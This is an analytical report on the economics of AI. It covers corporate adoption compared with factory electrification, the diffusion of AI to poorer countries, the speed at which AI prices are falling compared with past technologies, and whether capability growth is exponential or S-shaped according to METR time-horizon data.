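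Larger companies are going further than smaller ones with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps of work on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40 percent said their company was scaling agents, the stage after experiments and pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent.

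In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as in 2025. Only about 6 percent called the effect significant and put it at 5 percent of operating profit or more, also unchanged. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. More than a third of the respondents work for billion-dollar companies, so these percentages are a poor guide to the typical firm. The comparison between years is more useful, and it shows that large companies are using more AI but that no more of them are profiting from it.

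### How factories changed for electricity

Factory owners had a similar experience with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines had to stand near a shaft, with those needing the most power closest to the engine. Factories often had several storeys, which kept the shafts short. The whole system turned even when only a few machines were in use.

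At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done. Some owners then used several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. Owners could remove the shafts altogether only when each machine had its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

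In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Around 1900, nearly two decades after Edison opened his Pearl Street station, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power. They took about two more decades to reach roughly half. David argued that owners with serviceable steam-era buildings had little reason to scrap them for a better layout, so the new designs spread as firms built new plants, especially in the 1920s.

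Factories therefore took time to get motors, and then more time to change their layouts to suit the motors. Counting factories with at least one motor would have missed the second delay, just as counting firms that use AI now misses the time they take to reorganize their work around it.

### What reorganising for AI would involve

Giving employees a chatbot is like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old drive shaft. Someone may draft a contract in an hour instead of a day, but it still waits a week for the same three people to approve it. The equivalent of rebuilding the factory is changing the order of the work and who does it, so that an AI system carries a job through several steps and people check it where mistakes would be serious. Firms may also have to merge jobs, give decisions to different people and open up records that software can't currently reach.

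The most direct evidence that some firms have begun to reorganise comes from interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). They said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. *Working with AI* scored nearly 300 uses by how much value the company reported and how much the company had to change, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. Handing out licences alone led to uneven adoption and modest gains. Some companies that did better widened people's roles so that one person could do a piece of work from start to finish.

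Their difficulties also resembled those of the half-converted factory. When programmers wrote code faster, reviewing it and closing sales became the bottlenecks. One company tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process, but the reviewers resisted. The interviews show how reorganisation happens but not how common it is, because Anthropic sells the product, chose the companies for variety, not representativeness, and relied on the companies' own estimates of value.

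McKinsey, which sells advice on reorganisation, likewise found that the most successful 6 percent were more likely to redesign their work around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which has no such commercial interest, found that firms using AI more widely also performed better commercially. But neither comparison rules out the possibility that successful firms have more money and time to spend on AI.

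Firms in general show little sign yet of anything like the rebuilt factory. Most use AI in a few office functions, and production is among the areas where they use it least. In mid-2026, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues similarly concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

If David's explanation applies to AI, new firms should reorganise first, because they have no old procedures to undo. Kristina McElheran, one of the researchers behind the 2018 figures, said in a July statement quoted in CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* that the changes AI requires cause friction, particularly at established firms. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI, but their figures don't show whether those firms organise work differently. Changing a procedure is cheaper than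 replacing a building, so firms might reorganise for AI faster than factories did for electricity, though the flat profit figures don't suggest that they have.

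## Is AI reaching poorer countries sooner than past technologies did?

ChatGPT reached users in almost every country within days of its release, whereas the telephone and electricity each took about half a century to reach the average country. But people in poorer countries use AI much less. In the first quarter of 2026, 27.5 percent of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI, compared with 15.4 percent in the "Global South", according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). So far, AI has broken the historical pattern of long delays before a technology arrives, but it has repeated the pattern of lower use in poorer countries after it arrives.

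### Late arrival and light use

In 1994, Vietnam had as many PCs per head as the United States had in 1980, which put it 14 years behind. A country can lag like this because it got the technology later or because it uses the technology less. If it only started late, it will eventually reach the same level, but if it uses the technology less, it will stay below that level.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, and later Comin and Mestieri, separated the two effects by fitting a curve to each technology in each country. In simplified form:

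y = m + g·t + c·ln(t − T − D)

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology a country uses in year t, T is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. The logarithmic term rises steeply after the technology arrives and then flattens, while g·t adds steady long-run growth. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and lighter use lowers m, which moves the curve down.

Only the lag, D, changes how fast the curve is bending at a given date, so economists can estimate it even where nobody recorded the first use. Suppose a technology dates from 1900 and the year is 1940. In a country with a lag of 10 years, the technology has been present for 30 years, and the logarithmic term adds about 3 percent a year (taking c as 1). In a country with a lag of 30 years, it has been present for 10 years, and the term adds about 10 percent a year. Fast growth that is slowing down therefore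 points to a recent arrival. The differences that remain after allowing for the lag and the size of each country's economy reflect how intensively countries use the technology.

The method needs good data. WIPO's economists applied it to 31 technologies and discarded 43 percent of the country–technology pairs because the estimates were imprecise or put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

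### The record for 31 technologies

In the remaining pairs, the average adoption lag was 41 years. The only technologies in the economists' data invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years, so the 15-year average their summary gives for such technologies looks too high. Differences between technologies alone account for 58 percent of the variation in lags, compared with 28 percent for differences between countries alone.

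The table gives some of the averages. Intensity is relative to a group of 17 advanced economies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Intensity of use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| PCs | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
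| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Across all 31 technologies, WIPO's economists estimated that developing economies' intensity of use was 53 percent of that in advanced economies. That is probably too high, because the average used to calculate it includes the advanced economies. When the economists compared the two groups directly and weighted each technology equally, they got 44 percent.

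Over two centuries, the delay in adopting new technologies shrank faster in developing economies than in advanced ones. For each year later that a technology was invented, the delay was 1.2 percent shorter in developing economies and 0.7 percent shorter in advanced ones. But among technologies invented before 1990, developing economies' relative use fell by about 0.3 percent for each later year of invention. Comin and Mestieri had earlier also found that delays shrank while gaps in use widened.

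WIPO's economists see the narrower gap in use for technologies invented after 1990 as a sign that digital technologies give poorer countries a better chance to catch up. But the evidence is thin, because those technologies are only 2G, 3G and 4G. The data also count everyone living within range of a network, whether or not they use it, which is closer to measuring a technology's arrival than its use. The internet, which the data date to before 1990, is a closer parallel to AI, and its gap in use was wide.

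### How quickly AI arrived

According to WIPO, the United States generated more than 70 percent of the world's traffic to generative AI services when ChatGPT launched, about 25 percent a month later and about 20 percent after that. WIPO says this happened because the internet was already in place almost everywhere.

AI's lag looks less exceptional if it is counted from the kind of starting point WIPO's economists use for other technologies. They date the PC to 1973 and the internet to 1983, years before either had a mass market. The equivalent date for generative AI would be 2017 at the latest, when the transformer was introduced. That gives a lag of about five years, close to the internet's six and longer than 4G's two, so AI continues a decline in lags that was already well advanced. If the count starts with a mass-market product instead, AI had almost no lag. On either count, poorer countries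 got AI without the decades-long wait they had for electricity.

### The gap in use

Microsoft published its latest estimates of AI adoption, covering 147 economies, on September 22, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*, a report by the Colombian broadcaster Blu Radio, gives the new rates for the Global North and Global South. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

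| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

Microsoft describes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South as widening. It is widening in percentage points, but people in the South have remained a little over half as likely to use AI as people in the North.

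That is close to the 53 percent that WIPO's economists found for older technologies, but the two numbers measure different things. The WIPO estimate adjusts for the size of a country's economy, and Microsoft's doesn't. AI's gap would look smaller with the same adjustment. WIPO reports that India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico use generative AI far more than their income, electricity consumption or search traffic would predict. The WIPO estimate also reflects how much each user uses a technology, while Microsoft counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools during the period. *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?*, from the Polish business site Forsal.pl, explains that a single visit counts as much as daily use. If people in poorer countries also use AI less often, the gap in total use is wider than the table shows.

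The two groups also overlap. In the second quarter, Costa Rica's rate was 29.7 percent, close to Finland's 30.6, while Brazil's was 20.2. Forsal.pl also notes that Microsoft's "North" includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which have the highest rates in the world.

### How Microsoft estimates use

Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from its own products. These are mainly Windows computers and services such as the Bing search engine and the Copilot assistant, and they only partly cover Apple machines, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Δύο ταχυτήτων ο πλανήτης στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Microsoft then scales up the counts to each country's population aged 15 to 64, using the share of people online and the market shares of operating systems and devices. To do this, it has to assume how people behave on devices it can't observe.

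Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the United States for the second quarter of 2026 was 33.0 percent, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*. That is about half the survey figure of 62 percent of American adults who said in May that they used generative AI. The figures differ partly because the survey relies on what people report, while Microsoft counts people who visited one of the tools on its list in a particular period. Someone who uses AI inside another program might say yes to the survey and not appear in Microsoft's count. Microsoft also acknowledges that its measure doesn't yet include every new AI service, according to the Finnish electronics site ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

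Microsoft's figures likely also omit people who use AI only on a phone or a Mac. Most of the error is probably in Microsoft's figures, since Pew's separate survey gave similar results to the American one in 2024.

The size of the undercount probably varies between countries, which makes Microsoft's ranking of the United States at 21st, well behind France and Britain, doubtful. In 2024 surveys, Americans were well ahead of the French and British in weekly use of ChatGPT, and in surveys from the winter of 2025–26, American firms were ahead of British ones in AI use. The French and British may have overtaken Americans since 2024, but undercounting Apple devices could produce the same ranking.

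The same problem could distort the comparison between North and South, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Microsoft would miss more users in the North if Apple devices are more common there, and more in the South if more people there go online only by phone.

China is the largest uncertainty. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that Microsoft's coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft put China's rate at 16.4 percent in early 2026, while earlier official Chinese statistics had put it much higher. The world average implies that the North has about a fifth of the world's working-age people, so Microsoft must count China in the South, where it makes up a little under a quarter of the working-age population. If China's true rate were double Microsoft's estimate, the South's rate would rise by nearly four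 points and the latest gap would shrink from 12.6 points to about 9. ETN reports that Microsoft plans to widen its measure in the next report and expects rates to rise, especially China's. The gap may therefore appear to narrow only because the method has changed, much as the Census Bureau's new question raised the figure for American firms.

### What holds use back

Microsoft attributes the gap to shortages of electricity, internet access and digital skills. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South, so internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use. AI arrived quickly because the internet was already there, but the calculation shows that relying on the internet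 also limits AI use where fewer people are online.

Language is a bigger barrier to AI than it was to electricity or cars. Countries whose languages have little digital text for training models, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after allowing for income and internet access, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Breeders of hybrid corn had a similar problem in the American South, where each locality needed its own hybrid. But AI developers can improve one model's performance in many languages, which should shorten the delay.

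Some of that improvement has already happened. On a general knowledge test, one of OpenAI's 2023 models answered 50 percent of questions correctly in Japanese and 70 percent in English. Its successor in August 2024 scored 80 percent in Japanese and 89 percent in English. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 34 percent in Japan, 43 percent in South Korea and 31 percent in Laos. Microsoft credits AI's better language skills for part of the growth in Asia, but Japan and South Korea also introduced policies to promote AI during this period, so it is unclear how much language contributed.

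Price may matter less than it did for earlier technologies, because many AI services are free. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes rapid growth in Africa for DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its model. Promotion and partnerships with the Chinese technology company Huawei also contributed to this growth.

People in poorer countries also use AI for different things. Microsoft found that homework questions made up a 32 percent larger share of Copilot conversations in the South than worldwide, and teaching oneself new skills a 29 percent larger share, Blu Radio reports. People in the North used it relatively more for shopping research, advice and looking up information. Microsoft links the pattern partly to the South's younger population. Copilot's users may not be typical, and shares of conversations don't measure how much people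 use AI.

### Later on the same curve, or on a lower one?

A widening gap doesn't by itself mean the South will stay behind. If two regions follow the same S-curve and one starts later, the gap in percentage points grows until the leader is past the halfway point, then closes. But on a shared curve, the later region should grow faster in percentage terms because it has more room left. Between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South. That suggests the South is on a slower curve, just as Georgia's corn growers were on a slower curve than Iowa's. However, errors in Microsoft's estimates could easily produce a difference this small.

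The South currently trails the North in AI use by between about one and three and a half years. The North passed the South's current rate of 16 percent no later than the first half of 2025, and ChatGPT is only three and a half years old. Vietnam's 14-year lag in PCs was far longer, but nobody could have measured a lag that long in the PC's early years. In 1984, no country could have been more than three years behind American use of the IBM PC, because it came out in 1981.

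## Are AI's costs falling faster than those of past technologies?

Companies can offer free chatbots partly because a language model of any given quality soon becomes much cheaper to run. "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that this cost falls 13-fold a year. Computing got cheaper by only about 20 percent a year. But the computing figure is an index of prices across a whole market, while Epoch's tracks the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of quality. When economists measure AI prices the way they measure computer prices, AI prices still fall faster, but by a much smaller margin.

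### Cost against output and cost against time

Two simple models describe how costs fall. The older comes from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied aeroplane production in 1936. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

c = c₀ · x^−b

Here c is the cost of a unit, x is the number of units produced so far, c₀ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^−b, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^−b. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Ford's Model T followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

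Moore's law began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its general form, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much people produce:

c = c₀ · e^−mt

Farmer and Lafond applied this version to 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows at a steady rate g, because then m = b·g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the laws on 51 products and technologies. The two forecast about equally well because output had usually grown along a fairly smooth exponential. Nagy and colleagues had found much the same in 2013. It is therefore rarely possible to tell from the data whether costs fall with experience or with time. Lower costs can also cause output to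 grow, because people buy more when prices fall.

### How fast earlier prices fell

| Technology | Period | Approximate fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1800–1992 | 4% |
| Solar panels | since 1980 | 10% |
| Computing | 1960–2000 | 20% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2007 | 35% |
| DNA sequencing | 2007–2011 | 80% |

The figure for light comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who in the 1990s calculated what people had paid for a given amount of light from candles, oil lamps, gas and electric bulbs. Conventional price indexes track the prices of lamps and fuel rather than the price of light, so they missed most of the fall. Indexes of AI prices have a similar problem.

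DNA sequencing is the closest precedent for how fast AI's costs are falling. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in October 2007 to under $8,000 in October 2011, a drop of more than fivefold a year. Laboratories were switching to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the decline slowed sharply once they had all switched. A single change of method can therefore produce a few years of very fast decline.

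### The price of a fixed standard

Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022. By October 2024 a small Google model scored higher for $0.07, a 286-fold fall. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and several target scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of about 50-fold.

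The top of that range rests on very little data. It comes from four models, released within seven months, that matched GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, on the science questions. The price fell about sixtyfold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12. Converted to a yearly rate, that is roughly 900-fold, but the price never actually fell that far. The lowest rates come from longer records. The price of matching GPT-3's score fell from $60 in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about tenfold a year.

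Even a tenfold price drop each year is faster than the steepest fall in DNA sequencing costs. But a cheap model that matches GPT-4o on one test may not match it on other tasks, whereas a sequenced genome is much the same whichever machine reads it.

### A learning rate for AI

Turning the GPT-3.5 figures into a learning rate requires an estimate of how much cumulative output grew over the same 22 months. No one publishes that, so any figure is an assumption. Suppose that the total number of tokens ever produced rose 1,000-fold, or about ten doublings. This is a little slower than the fiftyfold yearly growth that Sam Altman reported for OpenAI in 2024. Then:

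b = ln(286) / ln(1,000) = 5.66 / 6.91 = 0.82

learning rate = 1 − 2^−0.82 = 43 percent

Solar panels have a learning rate of about 20 percent. The next table shows how far the result depends on the assumption.

| Assumed growth in cumulative output | Doublings | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 57% |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 43% |
| 100,000-fold | 17 | 29% |
| 43 million-fold | 25 | 20% |

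AI's learning rate would equal solar's only if AI output had grown 43 million-fold in 22 months, which is implausible, so AI's price probably does fall more with each doubling of output. But the speed of the doublings explains more of the difference in price declines. Solar's two rates imply that its output doubled about every two years, while AI's doubled about every two months under the 1,000-fold assumption. On a logarithmic scale, AI's price fell about 29 times as fast as solar's. The higher learning rate accounts for a factor of about 2.5 and the faster doublings for a factor of about 11.5.

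If experience lowers the price, the fall should slow when growth in use slows. With a learning rate of 43 percent and output that doubled once a year, the price would fall 43 percent a year instead of more than twentyfold. But Wright's law may fit AI poorly. The factories Wright studied got better at building much the same aeroplane, while AI's price falls mostly when a developer releases a new model, which depends on research as well as on practice in running the old one.

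### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of a finished piece of work depends partly on how many tokens a model uses, and newer models often use far more. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, may use orders of magnitude more tokens than other models on the same benchmark, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). Prices per token also vary widely, and newer models are not always cheaper. The 2026 list prices in *EEGAgentBench* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at exactly twice the price of GPT-5.4. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a test of AI agents on data analysis, a task cost $0.055 with the cheap Chinese model GLM and $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at October 2026 list prices.

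*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for token use by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the tokens a model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, it estimates how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell. The main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

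The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year for a set of competition mathematics problems. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but the 90 percent interval ran from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the range as five- to tenfold a year. This is much slower than Epoch's median, partly because counting tokens removes some of the apparent gain and partly because the period excludes the rapid early price cuts of 2023.

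The rate also depended on how good a model the buyer needed. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. So much of the fast decline was in the cost of abilities that had been new and expensive a year earlier.

Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If a token becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the best result costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost per run had stayed constant. Progress would have been about half as fast on GPQA-Diamond, where higher spending accounted for much of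 the improvement, but less than a fifth slower on the mathematics and software tests.

Epoch's 13-fold figure is also based on the cost of completing tasks. Emberson and Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* estimates it from the cheapest way to reach each level of performance since 2023, across any combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit. Buyers get that saving only by switching to the cheapest option whenever it changes.

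### A price index for the whole market

National statisticians need a single price index for a whole market, including buyers who don't switch. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built one for text and code models, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers.

The usual way to measure software prices is to track each product's price from month to month. By that method, AI got only 7 percent cheaper a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because providers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale. The method misses the improvement that comes from new models, which are priced about the same as the old ones but do more. The same problem arose with microprocessors once makers stopped cutting the prices of chips already on the market.

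Zhu therefore used a hedonic index, which estimates what buyers pay for quality and then tracks the price of a constant amount of it. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single measure of each model's capability and fitted, in simplified form:

log(price) = α + β · capability + δ(month)

β is the price of extra capability, and the change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. By this measure AI became about 40 percent cheaper a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average posted price rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from better models.

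This is the closest comparison to computing's price decline of 20 percent a year, which is also adjusted for quality. AI's price has fallen roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found similar rates using a different method. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models (a fall of about 47 percent a year) and every 1.55 years for the middle class (about 36 percent).

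Zhu's index covers only 18 months. Half of its decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and it did not fall from January to July 2026. Because the index counts every model equally, it may also miss savings from buyers switching to cheaper models. For 56 models for which Zhu had 2025 usage data, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold in a year, and about twentyfold when he gave heavily used models more weight. Those models came from a single marketplace, and he used a different version of the index for them, so the effect of weighting may not be the same size across the whole market.

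The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Six of the ten tests that linked Zhu's capability scale together showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the estimated fall in price to about 30 percent a year. Under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, the results were then consistent with no fall at all. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

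### Why the price per task can rise or fall

In the August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models had increased token use faster than token prices fell. He withdrew that result in November. The revised estimates have different signs:

| Method | Months covered | Change in log price per task, annual rate |
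|---|---|---|
| All months pooled | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 |
| Rolling 7-month window | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 |
| Rolling 13-month window | March 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 |

A rolling window gives no result until it has filled with data, so a longer window starts the series later. Each row therefore covers a different period in a market where prices move in jumps. The 95 percent interval in every row includes both a rise and a fall.

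The token counts are a more basic problem. Artificial Analysis, a research firm, measured each model's tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month, so the estimates don't capture any change in a model's token use over its life. They also include only 14 of the 87 models that formed Emberson and Roodman's cheapest routes, so they don't contradict the 13-fold figure. Both may be right if buyers who always chose the cheapest option saved a great deal while the average price per task hardly changed.

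### Prices, margins and real efficiency

These figures are all prices, which can fall even when costs don't. A company might accept a smaller profit, or sell at a loss to win customers. The newsletter The Signal reported in August 2026 that Google was offering its Gemini 3.7 Flash model at half price until the end of the year. Companies can also reverse such cuts. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) reports that its researchers bought access to a DeepSeek model in two batches and paid about twice as much for the second.

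Posted prices also leave out private discounts, and firms can lower their bills by choosing weaker models. Ramp's customers paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down 41 percent from $1.15 in March, according to Fortune (2026). But the most advanced models' share of their use dropped from 53 to 45 percent between early August and September, so part of the price drop reflects a shift to less advanced models. Despite lower prices, spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to a June report in Fortune (2026).

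Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate efficiency gains from shrinking profit margins by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competing hosts can't charge much more than their costs, and prices should follow costs closely. The price of reaching a fixed score with open models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 4.7 on the mathematics problems, compared with 5.3 and 11.7 for all models together. By this reasoning, shrinking margins explain little of the yearly fall on the science questions but a factor of about 2.5 on the mathematics.

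Better chips account for some of the rest. The cost of a given amount of computing fell about 30 percent a year, somewhat faster than in the earlier computer era. After adjusting for that decline, an improvement of about threefold a year remains, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. They use "algorithms" to cover every improvement other than chips, including better training data, designs that use only part of the model for each token, and small models trained to imitate large ones. Carollo and colleagues cite the threefold figure in their review for the Federal Reserve.

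The evidence for this estimate is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Its 90 percent intervals run from about 1.4-fold to nearly 8-fold a year. It also uses only the open models that offered the best value when they came out. Among all open models, algorithmic efficiency improved 1.9-fold a year on the mathematics problems and got slightly worse on the science questions. Gundlach and colleagues support the estimate with a separate study in which AI's energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 on unchanged hardware, but that is only about 1.8-fold a year.

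Even a 1.8-fold improvement each year would cut costs by about 44 percent a year, before counting any gain from chips. That is more than twice computing's long-run rate. But computing kept up its pace for four decades, while the AI price data cover about five years. Chips may also contribute less for a while, since Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data-centre inputs have become more expensive.

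## Is AI capability growing exponentially or along an S-curve?

AI prices fall largely because each new generation of models can do what previously required a more expensive model. How long that continues depends on whether AI's abilities keep growing at their present rate or level off, as hybrid corn did. Up to November 2026, the main open-ended measures show no levelling off on tasks whose results a program can check. But these measures, like early data on any S-curve, are little help in predicting whether growth will level off later.

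### How soon a ceiling would show

On a logistic curve like the one for hybrid corn, the growth rate falls only in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If a quantity doubles every four months when it is far below the ceiling, its doubling time is still only 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling and 8 months at half.

Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. With a ceiling of K hours, the length h after t months is:

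h = K / (1 + (K − 1) · 2^(−t/4))

The table compares a ceiling of 100 hours (two and a half working weeks) with one of 10,000 hours (about five working years).

| Months from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 64 | 39 |
| 36 | 512 | 487 | 84 |
| 48 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 98 |

The best-known real measurements come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, and METR (2026) estimates that they are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In this example, the logistic curve falls to half the exponential's value only when it reaches half its ceiling, which takes 27 months with the lower ceiling and 53 months with the higher one. Measuring many models would reveal the bend somewhat sooner, but the models all attempt the same tasks, so the measurement errors don't fully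 cancel out.

### Tests with a maximum score

Item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, shows why benchmark scores out of 100 trace an S-curve. It gives the chance p that a model answers a question correctly as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α − θ))

Here α is the model's ability and θ is the question's difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every year, p follows a logistic curve over time.

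*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) infers diminishing returns from scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Yearly gains shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But steady progress would also have produced shrinking gains, because scores are capped at 100 percent. A model that goes from 80 to 90 percent has halved its errors, and halving them again adds only 5 points.

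Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments whose rules a system has to work out for itself. Astra got that score with special software that rival developers can't use, and it scored 62.7 percent with the standard software. Two months after Astra's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Astra scored 9.6 percent and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 percent. Every model scored zero in law. So the same model can be near the top of one test's S-curve and at the bottom of another's, depending on how hard the designers made each test.

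### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI model then attempts the task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

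p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. This horizon describes how hard a task the model can do. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

The METR plot also relies on a logistic curve, but one that runs over task length instead of calendar time. *How to game the METR plot* claims that assuming this curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. However, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit doesn't use release dates. If models had stopped improving for two years, the trend would have gone flat.

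The first five horizons below come from the January update of METR (2026). The Opus 4.6 figure is from March, and the Astra figure is from November, as reported in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
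| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the set of tasks, which METR expanded from 170 to 228 in January 2026.

| Counting models from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
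| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated time horizon by 35 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. So changing the tasks alone can shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

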